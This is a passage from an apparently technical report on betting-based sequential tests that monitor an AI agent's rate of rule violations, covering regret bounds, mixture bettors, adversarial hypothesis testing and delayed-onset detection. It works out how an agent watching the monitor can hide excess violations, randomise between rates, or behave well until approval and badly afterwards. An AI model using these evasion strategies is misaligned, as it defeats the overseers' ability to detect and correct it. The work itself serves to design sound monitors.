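where W_n is the bettor's wealth and W*_n is the wealth of the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight. A regret guarantee is an upper limit on R_n that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary who sees each stake first. In the example of odd and even rounds the regret after 100 rounds is about 115, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

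Comparing Skeptic only with constant bets of the form 1 + λ(Y − p0) is less narrow than it may look. *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (Clerico, 2024) proves that if the null fixes the mean of each outcome given the past, then for any e-process, some sequence of bets of this form does at least as well on all data.

With k violations in n rounds, write p̂ = k/n for the observed rate. If p̂ is above p0, the best constant bet is the one tuned to p̂. Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, show that for outcomes of 0 or 1 its log wealth is exactly n·KL(p̂‖p0), where

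KL(p̂‖p0) = p̂ log(p̂/p0) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p0))

is the relative entropy between the observed rate and the limit. It is zero when the two agree and grows roughly with the square of the gap.

If the alarm has not sounded, log W_n is below log(1/α). Adding the regret gives

n·KL(p̂‖p0) < log(1/α) + R_n.

Pinsker's inequality puts the relative entropy at no less than 2(p̂ − p0)². The excess is n(p̂ − p0), so

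excess < √(½·n·(log(1/α) + R_n)).

This argument does not depend on what the agent knows or how it chooses its violations. As long as the regret grows more slowly than n, the hidden excess per round shrinks towards zero.

### Which bettors have a regret guarantee

Suppose Skeptic uses a mixture, splitting his wealth equally among N pots that each play their own constant bet. His total is then never less than 1/N of what the best of these bets would have made from the full starting wealth, so his regret against the best bet on the grid is at most log N. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses this bound for leaderboards that stay valid as results arrive, and notes that with a fixed grid, every pot loses money if the true effect is below about half the smallest one on the grid. A mixture of the bets tuned to 10%, 20% and 50% would therefore miss an agent with a steady violation rate of 7%.

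With a mixture, the agent also gains nothing by timing its violations. Each pot's wealth depends on how many violations there have been, not on when they happened, so the total does too. For example, with a mixture spread evenly over all rates from 5% to 100%, a violation in the first round raises the wealth to 10.5, and a clean second round reduces it to 3.67. In the opposite order, the clean round halves the wealth and the violation then multiplies it by 7.33 instead of 10.5, but the wealth still ends at 3.67. Orabona and Jun cite a result of Ville's that, for bets on a coin, mixtures are the only strategies whose wealth doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes.

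Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, devised for investors in shares, is a mixture over all constant bets, from staking nothing to staking everything. In monitoring, the two "shares" are cash and a ticket that pays 1/p0 after a violation and nothing otherwise. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, cite a regret bound for one version of it,

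R_n ≤ ½ log(n + 1) + log 2,

which is 4.1 after 1,000 rounds and 7.6 after a million. Put into the inequality above, with relative entropy instead of Pinsker's approximation, it limits the excess to about 32 in 1,000 rounds and 1,080 in a million, counting the violation that sets off the alarm. The tester doesn't have to know the length of the run. According to Orabona and Jun, the regret bound is within 0.92 of the best that any strategy can achieve.

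Many testers prefer rules that need less computation. Online Newton steps adjust the stake after each round in the direction that would have made that round more profitable, and the adjustments shrink as data accumulate. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) describes a version that keeps the stake inside a prescribed set. Waudby-Smith and colleagues object that the method has no regret bound against the full range of constant bets, and that its wealth can grow more slowly than it should.

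This defect matters less for hidden misconduct than it seems. Suppose the cap on λ is ½. The best constant bet exceeds this cap only when the observed violation rate is above about 7.4%, so the cap still allows the best bet against a smaller breach. At higher rates, Skeptic's wealth still grows, but more slowly than it would without the cap, so the alarm comes later. Even at the cap, Skeptic needs 12 violations in a row to reach a wealth of 100, compared with two for the bet tuned to a 50% rate. Online Newton steps have logarithmic regret against all bets within the cap, which is enough to keep the hidden excess near the square root of the run length.

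Plug-in bets use the past violation rate as the guess for the next round. In their simplest form, they can bankrupt Skeptic. Suppose he bets nothing in round 1 because he has no record yet, and the agent violates. The past rate is now 100%, so he stakes all his wealth on another violation. If the agent behaves in round 2, Skeptic loses everything and can't bet again, so the test can't detect any later violations. In practice testers cap the stake, for example so that Skeptic can lose at most half his wealth in one round.

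A neater repair is to start the count with imaginary observations. Kumon, Takemura and Takeuchi, in *Capital process and optimality properties of a Bayesian Skeptic in coin-tossing games*, show that a bet tuned to

(A + past violations)/(A + B + past rounds),

with A and B positive, is exactly the bet of a mixture whose weights follow a beta distribution. One imaginary violation and one imaginary clean round are enough to turn the reckless rule into a bettor with a regret guarantee. This mixture sometimes bets on clean rounds, which a test of an upper limit forbids, so Skeptic has to sit those rounds out. Whenever the observed rate is above the limit, doing so changes his log wealth by no more than a logarithmic amount.

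Other plug-in rules are approximations. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) sets λ to the gap between the past average and p0, divided by the sum of the past variance and the squared gap. The derivation assumes that no single round changes the wealth much, which is a poor assumption when violations are rare. At a past rate of 20%, the formula sets λ to 0.82, while the best constant bet is 3.16. Wealth then grows at about 60% of the rate the best constant bet would give.

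The case for such rules is that regret bounds tend to have loose constants and heuristic bets have done very well in experiments. Orabona and Jun call these heuristics "a step back" because portfolio strategies can have both the guarantee and competitive numerical results. On ordinary data the dispute is mostly about speed, but a monitor whose stakes the agent can read should use a strategy with the guarantee.

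### Singh's bound for a mixture

Singh works out the limit for one explicit mixture. The tester plans H rounds and splits the wealth into H equal pots, with pot j tuned to the rate r_j = p0 + jΔ. The step Δ is (1 − p0)/(H + 1), so the pots cover the range from p0 to 1 evenly. The agent may follow any policy and may see the wealth at every moment. If execution stops for good when the wealth reaches 1/α, and H is at least 8, then on every sequence of outcomes

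excess ≤ √(½·H·(log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p0)/(4·p0).

The proof follows a single pot.

1. Suppose no alarm has sounded by round t. The pots together hold less than 1/α, so each pot does too. A pot started with 1/H, so its bet has multiplied its money by less than H/α.
2. The log of the factor by which pot j has grown is t·(KL(p̂‖p0) − KL(p̂‖r_j)). A pot gains to the extent that its rate describes the record better than the limit rate does.
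3. Some pot is tuned to within Δ/2 of the observed rate. For that pot, t·KL(p̂‖r_j) is less than ε, so almost nothing is lost by having a grid instead of the exact rate.
4. Therefore t·KL(p̂‖p0) is less than log(H/α) + ε, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into the square root.
5. The round that triggers the alarm can add at most one violation, hence the final 1.

Two edge cases need separate treatment. If the observed rate is less than half a step above p0, the excess is already below ½. If every round so far has been a violation, the top pot gives the bound.

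With p0 = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the formula bounds the hidden excess at about 91 violations in 1,000 rounds and 3,405 in a million, or 9% and 0.3% of all rounds. Most of the slack in these figures comes from Pinsker's inequality, which replaces the relative entropy with 2 times the squared gap, although near a rate of 0.05 it is about 10.5 times the squared gap. Solving step 4 directly lowers the bound for 1,000 rounds to about 45. Computing the mixture's wealth for each number of violations shows that the 81st violation in 1,000 rounds always brings the wealth to 100.

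| Largest excess, including the violation that triggers the alarm | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bet tuned to 50% | 170 | about 168,000 |
| Mixture, Singh's formula | 91 | 3,405 |
| Mixture, same proof with relative entropy | 45 | about 1,490 |
| Mixture, wealth computed directly | 31 | about 1,070 |

The formula is weakest for rare and serious violations, where a tester might need it most, because ε grows as p0 shrinks. With a limit rate of 0.001 and 1,000 rounds, it allows an excess of 362 violations. The mixture itself does far better, since its alarm is certain to go off by the eighth violation.

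A fixed bet can beat the mixture if the tester knows the length of the run and tunes the bet to it. Over exactly 1,000 rounds, a bet tuned to 7.2% allows at most 72 violations without an alarm, an excess of 22. But its wealth takes 13 violations in a row to reach 100, compared with two for the mixture. If the run continues to a million rounds, the agent can hide an excess of about 10,400. The result that the hidden excess grows linearly applies to a single fixed r as runs get longer.

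The mixture's breadth causes some delay. When the violation rate is a steady 20%, the bet tuned to exactly that rate takes about 33 rounds to raise the alarm, and the mixture takes about 46.

Excess is also measured from the limit p0, which may be well above the rate of a well-behaved agent. If an honest agent would violate in 1% of rounds and the limit is 5%, a dishonest one can add 40 violations per 1,000 rounds with no excess. Over a million rounds that is 40,000, far more than the mixture's 1,070, so the choice of limit can matter much more than the choice of bet. The bound also applies only to the number of violations, not their severity, so the agent may choose the most damaging ones available.

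### The best the agent can do in 100 rounds

Singh used backward induction to compute how close an agent can get to the proven upper limit in runs of 100 rounds. The calculation starts from the last round and works back, finding for every round and every count of past violations the choice that gives the agent the highest expected excess. The settings come from two simulated tasks in which robots work together, and a violation is a command that brings them too close to each other. The limit rates are 0.225 and 0.45, α is 0.05, and the agent can raise the chance of a violation in any round to as much as 0.88, the value to which the fixed bet is tuned.

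| Limit rate | Fixed bet: highest expected excess | Mixture: highest expected excess | Singh's bound for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 35.22 | 13.73 | 21.57 |
| 0.45 | 24.40 | 14.49 | 20.88 |

The fixed bet's escape rate in the first task is 0.578, or 0.353 above the limit. Over 100 rounds, this excess adds up to 35.3, almost exactly what the best policy achieves. The agent just holds the wealth steady for the whole run. The same calculation gives 24.4 for the second task.

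When Singh doubled the length to 200 rounds, the best excess against the mixture rose to about 19.8 and 21.3. These increases of 44% and 47% are close to the 41% that pure square-root growth would give. For an agent exactly at the limit, the mixture raised false alarms with probability 0.033 and 0.031, below its allowance. The mixture also let fewer violations through when Singh ran both monitors on live agents.

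### Why no test can do much better

An agent can hide a few extra violations from any test, because an honest agent's violation count also varies by chance. At a violation rate of 5%, the count over 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 7.

For any test, the chance of an alarm differs between an agent at rate p0 and one at a slightly higher rate q by at most the total variation distance between their records. Over H rounds, Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(H·KL(q‖p0)/2). Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.053 gives a relative entropy of 0.000093 per round, or 0.093 over 1,000 rounds, so the alarm probability can rise by at most about 0.22. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore catch this agent at most 23% of the time, even if the tester knew the rate of 0.053 in advance and waited until the end to decide. By a normal approximation, the best possible test catches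 it only about 3% of the time.

The agent in this example commits only 3 extra violations on average, and it doesn't need to know the wealth to do so. Over a million rounds, the same limit on the alarm probability allows 95. The number of extra violations grows with the square root of the number of rounds because the relative entropy depends on the square of the increase in the violation rate. If the agent halves that increase, the tester needs four times as many rounds to detect it.

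Singh uses a classical bound of this kind to estimate how many trials an assessment needs before deployment. Telling a rate of 0.45 from 0.46 with suitable error rates takes about 22,942 trials on average, but Singh's assessment allowed 40. By the same argument, an alarm with a 1% false alarm rate and 95% detection needs at least 45,000 rounds on average to expose the agent when its violation rate is 0.053. By then the agent has committed about 135 more violations than the limit allows.

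The same law applies to covert communication, where a sender tries to transmit without an eavesdropper noticing. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) recounts that a sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a channel while the eavesdropper's test does barely better than guessing. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) finds that the amount depends on all the noise remaining at the eavesdropper's detector, including what is left after imperfectly subtracting known signals. For a monitored agent, the noise is the ordinary variation in violations at the limit rate. Its standard deviation per round is √(p0(1 − p0)), so a limit of 50% gives an agent more than twice as much room to hide misconduct as a limit of 5%.

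### The law of large numbers as a contest

The mixture's guarantee is an instance of an older theorem, the game-theoretic version of the law of large numbers. Under the ordinary law, the observed rate of a random outcome approaches its true rate. Game-theoretic probability replaces the randomness with a contest in which Skeptic bets on outcomes that Reality chooses. Skeptic can bet so that, whatever Reality does, either his wealth grows without limit or the observed rate approaches the stated one.

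Kumon and colleagues show how fast the rate must approach p0. If Skeptic uses the beta mixture and his wealth stays bounded, the excess after n rounds can't keep rising more than slightly above √(p0(1 − p0)·n·log n). They also prove a one-sided version for a Skeptic who may bet only on violations. They find it remarkable that the strategy works, because Skeptic naively treats Reality as a coin with an unknown bias even though Reality is trying to beat him.

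On this reading, the theorem is as much about constraining the agent as about detecting its violations. An agent that sees the wealth can always avoid an alarm, if only by never violating. *Derandomization in Game-theoretic Probability* (2014) contains a general result of this kind for a game with unbounded outcomes. Whenever Skeptic can force an event, Reality has a strategy that makes the event happen while Skeptic's wealth never rises above its starting value. A mixture monitor may therefore never catch a careful agent, but that agent can escape only by bringing its violation rate down towards the limit.

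The guarantee for violations relies on each round counting for at most one. *Kolmogorov's strong law of large numbers in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2013) gives an explicit strategy for Reality in the game with unbounded outcomes. If the variances that Forecaster announces are large enough, Reality can stop the average from converging and still hold Skeptic's wealth to at most 1. Similarly, *Eventually LIL Regret* (2025) studies a mixture for unbounded data whose regret can grow linearly in the worst case. A tester who scores the damage done in each round, without an upper limit, therefore can't assume that the guarantee for violations still holds.

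The law also concerns only the number of violations. An agent that commits a violation in exactly every twentieth round breaks the conditional limit each time, but it has no excess violations and the mixture never grows. Kumon and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy cannot exploit patterns such as strict alternation, and suggest mixing in bets on patterns. If Skeptic set aside a tenth of his wealth and bet all of that part on a violation in every twentieth round, it alone would be worth 800 after the third violation. But an agent that knows the rule would choose a pattern he hadn't covered.

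### The cost of watching forever

The mixture allows an excess of order √(H log H), while no test can guarantee less than order √H. The logarithm arises partly because the mixture isn't given the length of the run in advance. Over a million rounds, a fixed bet tuned to that length would limit the excess to about 660, compared with 1,070 for the mixture.

A monitor that never stops can reduce the extra factor but not eliminate it. Agrawal and Ramdas construct a mixture that puts much of its money on very small stakes and still covers the whole range. Its regret is at most of order log n on every sequence, which no strategy can improve on against adversarial data. On what they call typical paths, the regret is only about log log V_n, where V_n is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and p0.

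Agrawal and Ramdas define a typical path as one on which Skeptic's wealth stays bounded, so even a scheming agent is on a typical path if it avoids the alarm forever. The better bound therefore applies to exactly the agents that a tester worries about. In the long run, their excess cannot keep exceeding √(2·V_n·log log V_n) by any fixed percentage. For an agent with a rate near 5%, this expression is about 475 after a million rounds, but the theorem is about the limit, and the bounds for finite runs are larger.

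The double logarithm is needed to avoid accusing honest agents. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an agent that violates independently with probability exactly p0 will, with probability 1, come arbitrarily close to this boundary infinitely often, so a monitor that treated every such excess as misconduct would eventually accuse it.

A double logarithm also appears in a different problem, as the log wealth a test gives up to stay valid at all times. Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, considers normally distributed data with an unknown mean, where the variance is 1 under the null and some smaller value s² under the alternative. Each planned length has a best possible bet. An e-process that tries to match the best bet at every length up to T must fall behind by about (1 − s²)·log log T in log wealth. With s = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000,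 that is a factor of about 7 in wealth. This loss disappears if the null is a single distribution and the alternative is known, since one likelihood ratio is then the best bet at every length. That exception doesn't apply to testing an AI agent, because the agent chooses the alternative.

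## When adapting gains the agent nothing

Adapting gains an agent almost nothing if misbehaving means being clearly over the limit in every round. A single fixed bet then detects an agent that watches the test's wealth about as fast as one that ignores the test. This requires that the good and the bad behaviours each form a convex set, and that the agent never crosses from one to the other. An agent just above its limit, however, can always hide a few violations, and it can hide many more by adapting if the bet is badly chosen.

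### Good and bad as two sets

Adversarial hypothesis testing sets the problem up as a choice between two sets of probability distributions for the outcome of one round, a good set G and a bad set B. The agent uses the same set for the whole run. Before each round, it looks at all earlier outcomes and picks any distribution from its set, and the next outcome follows that distribution. The tester knows both sets but not which one the agent is using.

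Suppose a good agent has a violation rate of at most 5% and a bad agent has one of at least 15%. A bad agent may then violate at a rate of 15% while Skeptic's capital is high and 60% while it is low, or follow any other plan that keeps the rate at 15% or more.

Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, worked out how well a test can do against such an agent. If the tester accepts a small fixed chance of missing a bad agent, the lowest achievable chance of a false alarm after n rounds shrinks roughly like e^(−En). The best possible exponent is

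E = min KL(b‖g), taken over all b in B and g in G,

where the relative entropy KL(b‖g) is now the sum Σ b(x) log(b(x)/g(x)) over all possible outcomes x. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, a finite minimum, and sets that are closed (they include their boundaries) and convex (they include every mixture of their members). The exponent is the same against an agent that picks one distribution at the start and never changes it.

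The two distributions that attain the minimum are the closest pair, here rates of 15% and 5%. Skeptic bets their likelihood ratio, so a violation multiplies his wealth by 3 and a clean round by 0.895. Against an agent at exactly 15%, his log wealth grows by

0.15 × log 3 + 0.85 × log(0.85/0.95) = 0.070

per round on average. Reaching a wealth of 100 takes log 100/0.070, or about 66 rounds on average. This ignores overshoot, since the last violation can carry the wealth past 100 to almost 300. With overshoot the average is at most 81 rounds, however a bad agent adapts.

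### Why reacting does not slow the bet

Write b* and g* for the closest pair. In each round Skeptic's wealth changes by the factor b*(x)/g*(x), and the proof has four steps.

1. A good agent cannot make this bet favourable. Because g* is the member of G closest to b*, shifting it slightly towards any other g in G cannot bring it closer. Written as a derivative, this condition becomes Σ g(x)·b*(x)/g*(x) ≤ 1, so the expected factor is at most 1 under every good distribution.
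2. A bad agent cannot hold the expected growth below E. Relative entropy obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem for convex sets, KL(b‖g*) ≥ KL(b‖b*) + KL(b*‖g*). Rearranged, it puts the expected log factor under any b in B at E or more.
3. Luck averages out. The log wealth after n rounds differs from the sum of its expected steps by random noise whose variance grows at most in proportion to n. The chance that it falls below n(E − ε) is therefore at most 4m²/(ε²n), where m is the largest possible size of a log factor. The same bound applies to every adaptive strategy.
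4. No test does better, because the agent can simply play b* or g* in every round. A classical result, the Chernoff–Stein lemma, limits every test between two fixed distributions to the exponent E.

In the example, the expected log factor for an agent with rate r is 1.21r − 0.111. This rises with r, so a bad agent that wants to delay the alarm should stay at exactly 15%, and seeing the wealth doesn't help it.

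An even simpler argument works for violation rates, including in short runs. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) uses a coupling, which runs two agents on the same random numbers, here one number between 0 and 1 per round. The adaptive agent violates if the number is below its chosen rate, and a comparison agent violates if it is below 0.15. A bad agent's rate is never below 0.15, so it violates whenever the comparison agent does. It therefore escapes detection no more often than the comparison agent, provided that extra violations never make the test less likely to raise an alarm.

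Suppose a tester watches 100 rounds and raises the alarm at 11 or more violations. An agent with a fixed violation rate of 5% triggers a false alarm in 1.1% of runs, and an agent with a fixed rate of 15% escapes detection in 9.9%. No adaptive agent in either set can raise these error rates.

### A closest pair with three outcomes

The closest pair is less obvious when rounds have more than two outcomes. Managoli and Prabhakaran give an example that could describe a severity budget in which a clean round counts 0, a minor violation 1 and a serious violation 2. Good behaviour has an average severity of 1/2, and the only bad distribution makes all three outcomes equally likely.

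The good distribution closest to the bad one gives a minor violation a probability of 0.226, a serious one 0.137 and a clean round 0.637. Skeptic's wealth is then multiplied by 1.48 after a minor violation, 2.43 after a serious one and 0.52 after a clean round. These factors rise in equal steps from clean to minor to serious, so the expected factor is exactly 1 for every good agent, whatever its mix of minor and serious violations. Against the bad distribution, Skeptic's log wealth grows by 0.21 per round on average.

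Statisticians call a pair least favourable if every threshold on the likelihood ratio has its worst error rates at that pair, as the 100-round count does at 5% and 15%. This is a stronger condition than being the closest pair, and the severity example has a closest pair but no least favourable pair. The theorem of Brandão and colleagues still gives the exponent there, but an adaptive agent might gain something that the exponent does not measure.

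Managoli and Prabhakaran found a case of this kind by restricting the tester's memory. Their tester has only S internal states and moves between them partly at random, while the agent sees every past state. They measure how often the tester's current verdict is wrong in the long run. With two states in the severity example, the lowest achievable error by their formulas is 33% against agents that never change and 37% against one that reacts to the state. With one extra state, a tester can do at least as well against the reacting agent as any tester with S states does against the unchanging ones.

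For rates of 5% and 15%, which form a least favourable pair, the agent gains nothing from seeing the state. Ten states are enough to reduce the error to about 0.4%. The tester must keep its random draws private until it uses them, and how much the agent would gain from knowing them in advance is an open question.

### Tests that stop when the evidence is clear

With a fixed number of rounds, lowering one error probability raises the other. If both must fall at the same exponential rate, the best exponent for telling a 5% rate from a 15% rate is only 0.015 per round. By a normal approximation, bringing both error probabilities down to 1% takes about 180 rounds.

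Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, let the tester stop at any time and declare the agent good or bad. They measure each error by the negative logarithm of its worst-case probability, divided by the longest average run. E_F is this exponent for false alarms, using runs with good agents, and E_M is the exponent for misses, using runs with bad agents. The achievable pairs are those with

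E_F × E_M ≤ min KL(b‖g) × min KL(g‖b).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.070 × 0.051. Requiring more evidence before an alarm raises E_F but lowers E_M, because runs with bad agents become longer. If the tester instead requires the test to almost always end within n rounds, both exponents can reach their limits at once, 0.070 for false alarms and 0.051 for misses.

The test tracks two likelihood ratios. One is Skeptic's wealth from betting on bad behaviour, using the pair of distributions (b, g) that minimises KL(b‖g). The other is a second bettor's wealth from betting on good behaviour, using the pair that minimises KL(g‖b). The test needs both ratios because relative entropy is not symmetric, so the two pairs can differ. The first bettor to reach his threshold decides the verdict.

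For violation rates, both pairs are 5% and 15%, and the second wealth is 1 divided by the first. With both thresholds at 100, each error has a probability of at most 1%. Allowing for overshoot, the test takes at most 81 rounds on average to flag a bad agent and at most 93 to clear a good one.

Modak and colleagues assume that there are finitely many outcomes, that the sets of distributions are closed, convex and do not overlap, and that an outcome possible under one distribution is possible under all of them. The last assumption excludes violation rates of exactly 0% or 100%. Restricting the sets to rates between 0.1% and 99.9% satisfies it and leaves the closest pair unchanged.

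These results concern two sets. With three or more, such as careful, careless and malicious agents, the worst case can include reacting to the past. According to *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2022), Fauß, Zoubir and Poor found least favourable distributions for this problem that depend on earlier observations. In Pan, Li and Tan's own game, the adversary picks one way of distorting the data for each hypothesis and keeps to it. They derive strategies such that neither side gains by changing its own as the permitted error shrinks to zero.

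### Mixtures that look innocent

Convexity matters because an agent can randomise. Brandão and colleagues show this with an adversary who has two coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time, and who picks one at random before each toss. Every toss then comes up heads with probability 1/2, whatever came before, so no test can tell these tosses from those of a fair coin.

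A monitored agent can do the same with rates of 1% and 20%. Before each round it privately chooses 1% with probability 0.79 and 20% with probability 0.21. The overall chance of a violation is

0.79 × 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.20 = 0.05

up to rounding, and the rounds are independent. The record has the same distribution as that of an agent that always violates at 5%, so no bet on the record can separate them, however long the run.

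If the tester defines bad as "either 1% or 20%", the set B has two members and is not convex. Adding their mixtures extends B to every rate from 1% to 20%, including the good rate of 5%. The smallest relative entropy is then zero, and so is the best exponent. Managoli and Prabhakaran note that assuming convex sets amounts to letting the adversary randomise, so a tester who expects randomisation should add the mixtures before looking for the closest pair.

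A ceiling on the rate avoids this problem, since averaging rates that are all at least 15% still gives at least 15%. The problem arises when a tester wants to detect any departure from a normal rate, in either direction. An agent can then mix rounds that are too clean with rounds that are too dirty, so that the average looks normal. The tester can tell these rounds apart only with more information, such as the type of task, if the agent uses the higher rate mainly on a recognisable type.

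### Agents that are bad only in some rounds

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that moves between the sets. For example, an agent with a violation rate of 15% in even rounds and 1% in odd rounds is neither good nor bad in the theorem's sense, because it exceeds the 5% limit in half the rounds and stays under it in the rest.

The bet on the closest pair adds 0.070 to Skeptic's log wealth in an average even round and subtracts 0.099 in an average odd one, for a net loss of about 0.014 per round. Skeptic loses even though the agent's overall violation rate is 8% and its excess over 5% grows by 30 violations every 1,000 rounds. An agent that always violates at 8% causes the same average loss. This can happen because rates between 5% and 15% belong to neither set, and 8% is below the bet's escape rate of 9.2%, above which log wealth grows on average.

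Moving the edge of the bad set closer to the limit covers more agents but slows the test. If bad means at least 6%, the growth is only 0.00099 per round, and reaching 100 takes about 4,600 rounds instead of 66. A mixture bet removes the need to choose an edge, because its bound on the excess doesn't require the agent to belong to a set. It would catch the alternating agent after roughly 1,000 rounds.

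Betting on the total count cannot catch an agent that compensates fully. Suppose every fifth task is a payment, and the agent violates at a rate of 15% on payments and never on other tasks, so its overall rate is 3%. If Skeptic bets only on payments, the agent is bad in every round he bets on, so the theorem applies again, and the alarm sounds after about 66 payments, or 330 rounds.

### Preparing for the worst pair

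The closest pair also helps when the record is unreliable. In 1965, Peter Huber proposed enlarging each hypothesis to include every distribution within a total variation distance ε of it. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. His test clips the likelihood ratio at a lower and an upper limit, so a few corrupted observations cannot ruin the test.

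If faulty recording can shift the chance of a recorded violation by up to 2 percentage points, a good agent at 5% may appear to violate at 7%, and a bad one at 15% may appear to violate at 13%. These are the closest the two rates can get. At these rates, growth drops to 0.022 per round, and the alarm takes about 205 rounds.

Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, turned Huber's test into a betting test with a guaranteed bound on its false-alarm rate. They proved that this bound holds even when an adversary chooses the corruption in each round after seeing the earlier data. But they derived their growth rates by assuming that a bad agent's data are independent and identically distributed. When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof of Brandão and colleagues extends these rates to adaptive agents. Huber's enlarged hypotheses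 are closed and convex, so as long as they don't overlap, a bet on their closest pair grows at least as fast as the stated rate.

### Learning the alternative instead

A bet built for the worst pair is slow to detect agents that are much worse. The table compares this bet with the best one Skeptic could make if it knew the agent's rate, and ignores overshoot.

| Agent's violation rate | Rounds to wealth 100, bet on the closest pair | Rounds to wealth 100, rate known |
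|---|---|---|
| 15% | 66 | 66 |
| 20% | 35 | 33 |
| 30% | 18 | 14 |
| 50% | 9 | 6 |

The loss can be larger when there are more outcomes. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, replace the worst-case bet with one based on past outcomes. Their null contains every distribution within a total variation distance ε of a nominal one, and the alternative is everything else. Before each round, Skeptic adds one to each outcome's past count and estimates the agent's distribution from the totals. He divides the estimate by the nominal distribution and clips the ratios so that the bet is fair under every distribution in the null. If the estimate lies within the null, he does not bet.

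In a simulation with ε = 0.05, four outcomes each had a nominal chance of 25%, but the data came from chances of 37%, 8%, 30% and 25%. The worst-case bet, which uses the least favourable pair, needed 195 rounds on average to reach a wealth of 20. The learning bet needed 98, and a bettor who knew the true distribution needed 53. Both were faster because the second outcome's chance fell from 25% to 8%, and the worst-case bet, designed for a fall to only 18%, does not fully exploit the larger drop.

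The guarantees only partly cover adaptive agents. The false-alarm proof assumes a null agent whose distribution never changes, but each bet is fair under every distribution in the null, so the guarantee also holds for an agent that switches between those distributions.

The theorems on growth and detection time assume independent, identically distributed data, but a regret bound still holds when the agent adapts. On every sequence of outcomes, the learning bettor's log wealth after n rounds is within log C(n + d − 1, d − 1) of the best fixed bet's, where d is the number of outcomes and C is the binomial coefficient. With four outcomes, this bound is 18.9 after 1,000 rounds.

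The bound limits how far an agent's overall frequencies can move outside the null before the alarm goes off, much as the bound on the excess limits violations. With four outcomes and an alarm threshold of 20, the frequencies can be at most 10.5 percentage points outside the null after 1,000 rounds without setting off the alarm, and at most 1.3 points after 100,000.

No guarantee of detection can cover every adaptive agent here, because the alternative is not convex, meaning that a mixture of distributions in it can fall outside it. For example, before each round an agent could toss a private fair coin to choose between two distributions over the four outcomes, (35%, 15%, 25%, 25%) and (15%, 35%, 25%, 25%). Both are well outside the null, but their average is the nominal distribution, 25% for each outcome, so the recorded outcomes look like those of an agent that follows the nominal distribution.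 Assuming that the agent always uses the same distribution rules this case out.

Saha and Ramdas add a second bettor for departures too small for the first to find quickly. This bettor studies the data up to a certain round, picks the set of outcomes that has come up too often, and bets on that set for the same number of rounds. An agent that knows the schedule could neutralise the second bettor by favouring some outcomes while the bettor is learning and others while it is betting. But the combined test gives each bettor half the starting wealth, so the regret bound still holds with log 2, about 0.7, added to it.

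## Agents that behave well first and badly later

A long spell of good conduct delays detection, because Skeptic loses part of his wealth in every clean round and has to win it back before the alarm can sound. He can avoid most of this delay by reserving capital for bets that start later, or all of it by accepting occasional false alarms. But if approval is final and ends inspection, an agent can behave well until it is approved and badly afterwards, and no change to the test prevents this.

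### How good conduct wears wealth down

In the worked example, the limit rate is 0.05 and the bet is tuned to 0.20, so each clean round multiplies Skeptic's wealth by 0.842. After 100 clean rounds, he has about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ left. Reaching the alarm threshold of 100 then takes 16 violations in a row, compared with four at the start of the run. If the agent instead violates at a steady rate of 20% after the clean rounds, the alarm takes about 156 more rounds on average, compared with 33 from the start of the run.

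The agent can reduce Skeptic's wealth without behaving perfectly. Log wealth falls by 0.172 in a clean round, and by an average of 0.156 per round if the agent violates 1% of the time. The agent doesn't need to see the wealth either, since behaving well is enough to reduce it. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because Skeptic is less likely to reach 100 by luck when it has less wealth.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the same weakness in tests used to decide when to retrain a prediction algorithm. Such a test works well early on but becomes less efficient as its capital shrinks. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, point out that any constant nonzero bet needs a recovery period that grows in proportion to the quiet period before it. When the change came after 4,000 ordinary observations, the median delay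 of an earlier monitor was roughly nine times as long.

A mixture over violation rates has this weakness too, because it can't earn more than the best single rate for the whole record. With a 5% limit, every 19 clean rounds allow one later violation. After a million clean rounds, an agent can violate more than 52,000 times in a row before its overall rate passes 5%, and until then no constant bet against the limit has made a profit.

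One response is to stop betting while nothing looks suspicious. The earlier monitor did this by setting bets below a cut-off to zero and not betting during a warm-up period. Liu and colleagues object that a higher cut-off saves money before the change but slows the reaction after it. They add that the right setting depends on how long the quiet period lasts, which the tester doesn't know.

### Keeping capital back for later starts

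A more reliable remedy is to spread the starting capital over all the rounds in which the agent might turn bad.

1. Before the first round, Skeptic divides his capital of 1 among infinitely many accounts, one for each possible starting round k. Account k receives 1/(k(k + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
2. Account k stays in cash until round k, so earlier clean rounds cost it nothing.
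3. From round k onwards, the account places the usual bet in every round.
4. The alarm sounds when all the accounts together reach 100.

The total is still the wealth of a player who started with 1 and made only fair bets, so a compliant agent has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm.

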